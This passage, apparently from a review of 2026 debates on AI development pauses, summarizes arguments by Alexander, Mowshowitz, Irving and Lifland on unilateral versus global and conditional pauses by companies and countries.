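| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days per model | Use of a new model to improve later ones | The calendar, unless an agency extends it | A government agency | Power to block training and release |

### Stopping alone

In March, Alexander's pause supporter denied that anyone was asking for a unilateral pause, but by the end of October Alexander was arguing against people who were asking for one. He called their strategy SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") and thought campaigners should concentrate on a global pause instead.

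In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thought people who resigned from laboratories and raised the alarm were plainly having an effect. Coxon's post is a good example. But he noted that he and Alexander both wanted a global pause and that their practical differences were smaller than they looked.

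Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thought Alexander had chosen the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version in which one company stops work on more capable models, on terms that suit its own teams, and moves its staff to alignment and products. It invites other companies to join and resumes training if they don't. It risks a limited part of its lead to find out whether its rivals will follow.

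Alexander proposed instead asking companies to promise to pause if others did. Irving denied that this was easier to get. A company that made this promise would later have to decide, from ambiguous evidence about its competitors, whether it was time to pause, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Stopping today requires no such judgement until the company decides whether to restart.

Lifland applied similar reasoning to countries. He wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. Meanwhile, American diplomats would try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and he named MIRI's draft agreement as one possible deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he wanted the United States to resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.
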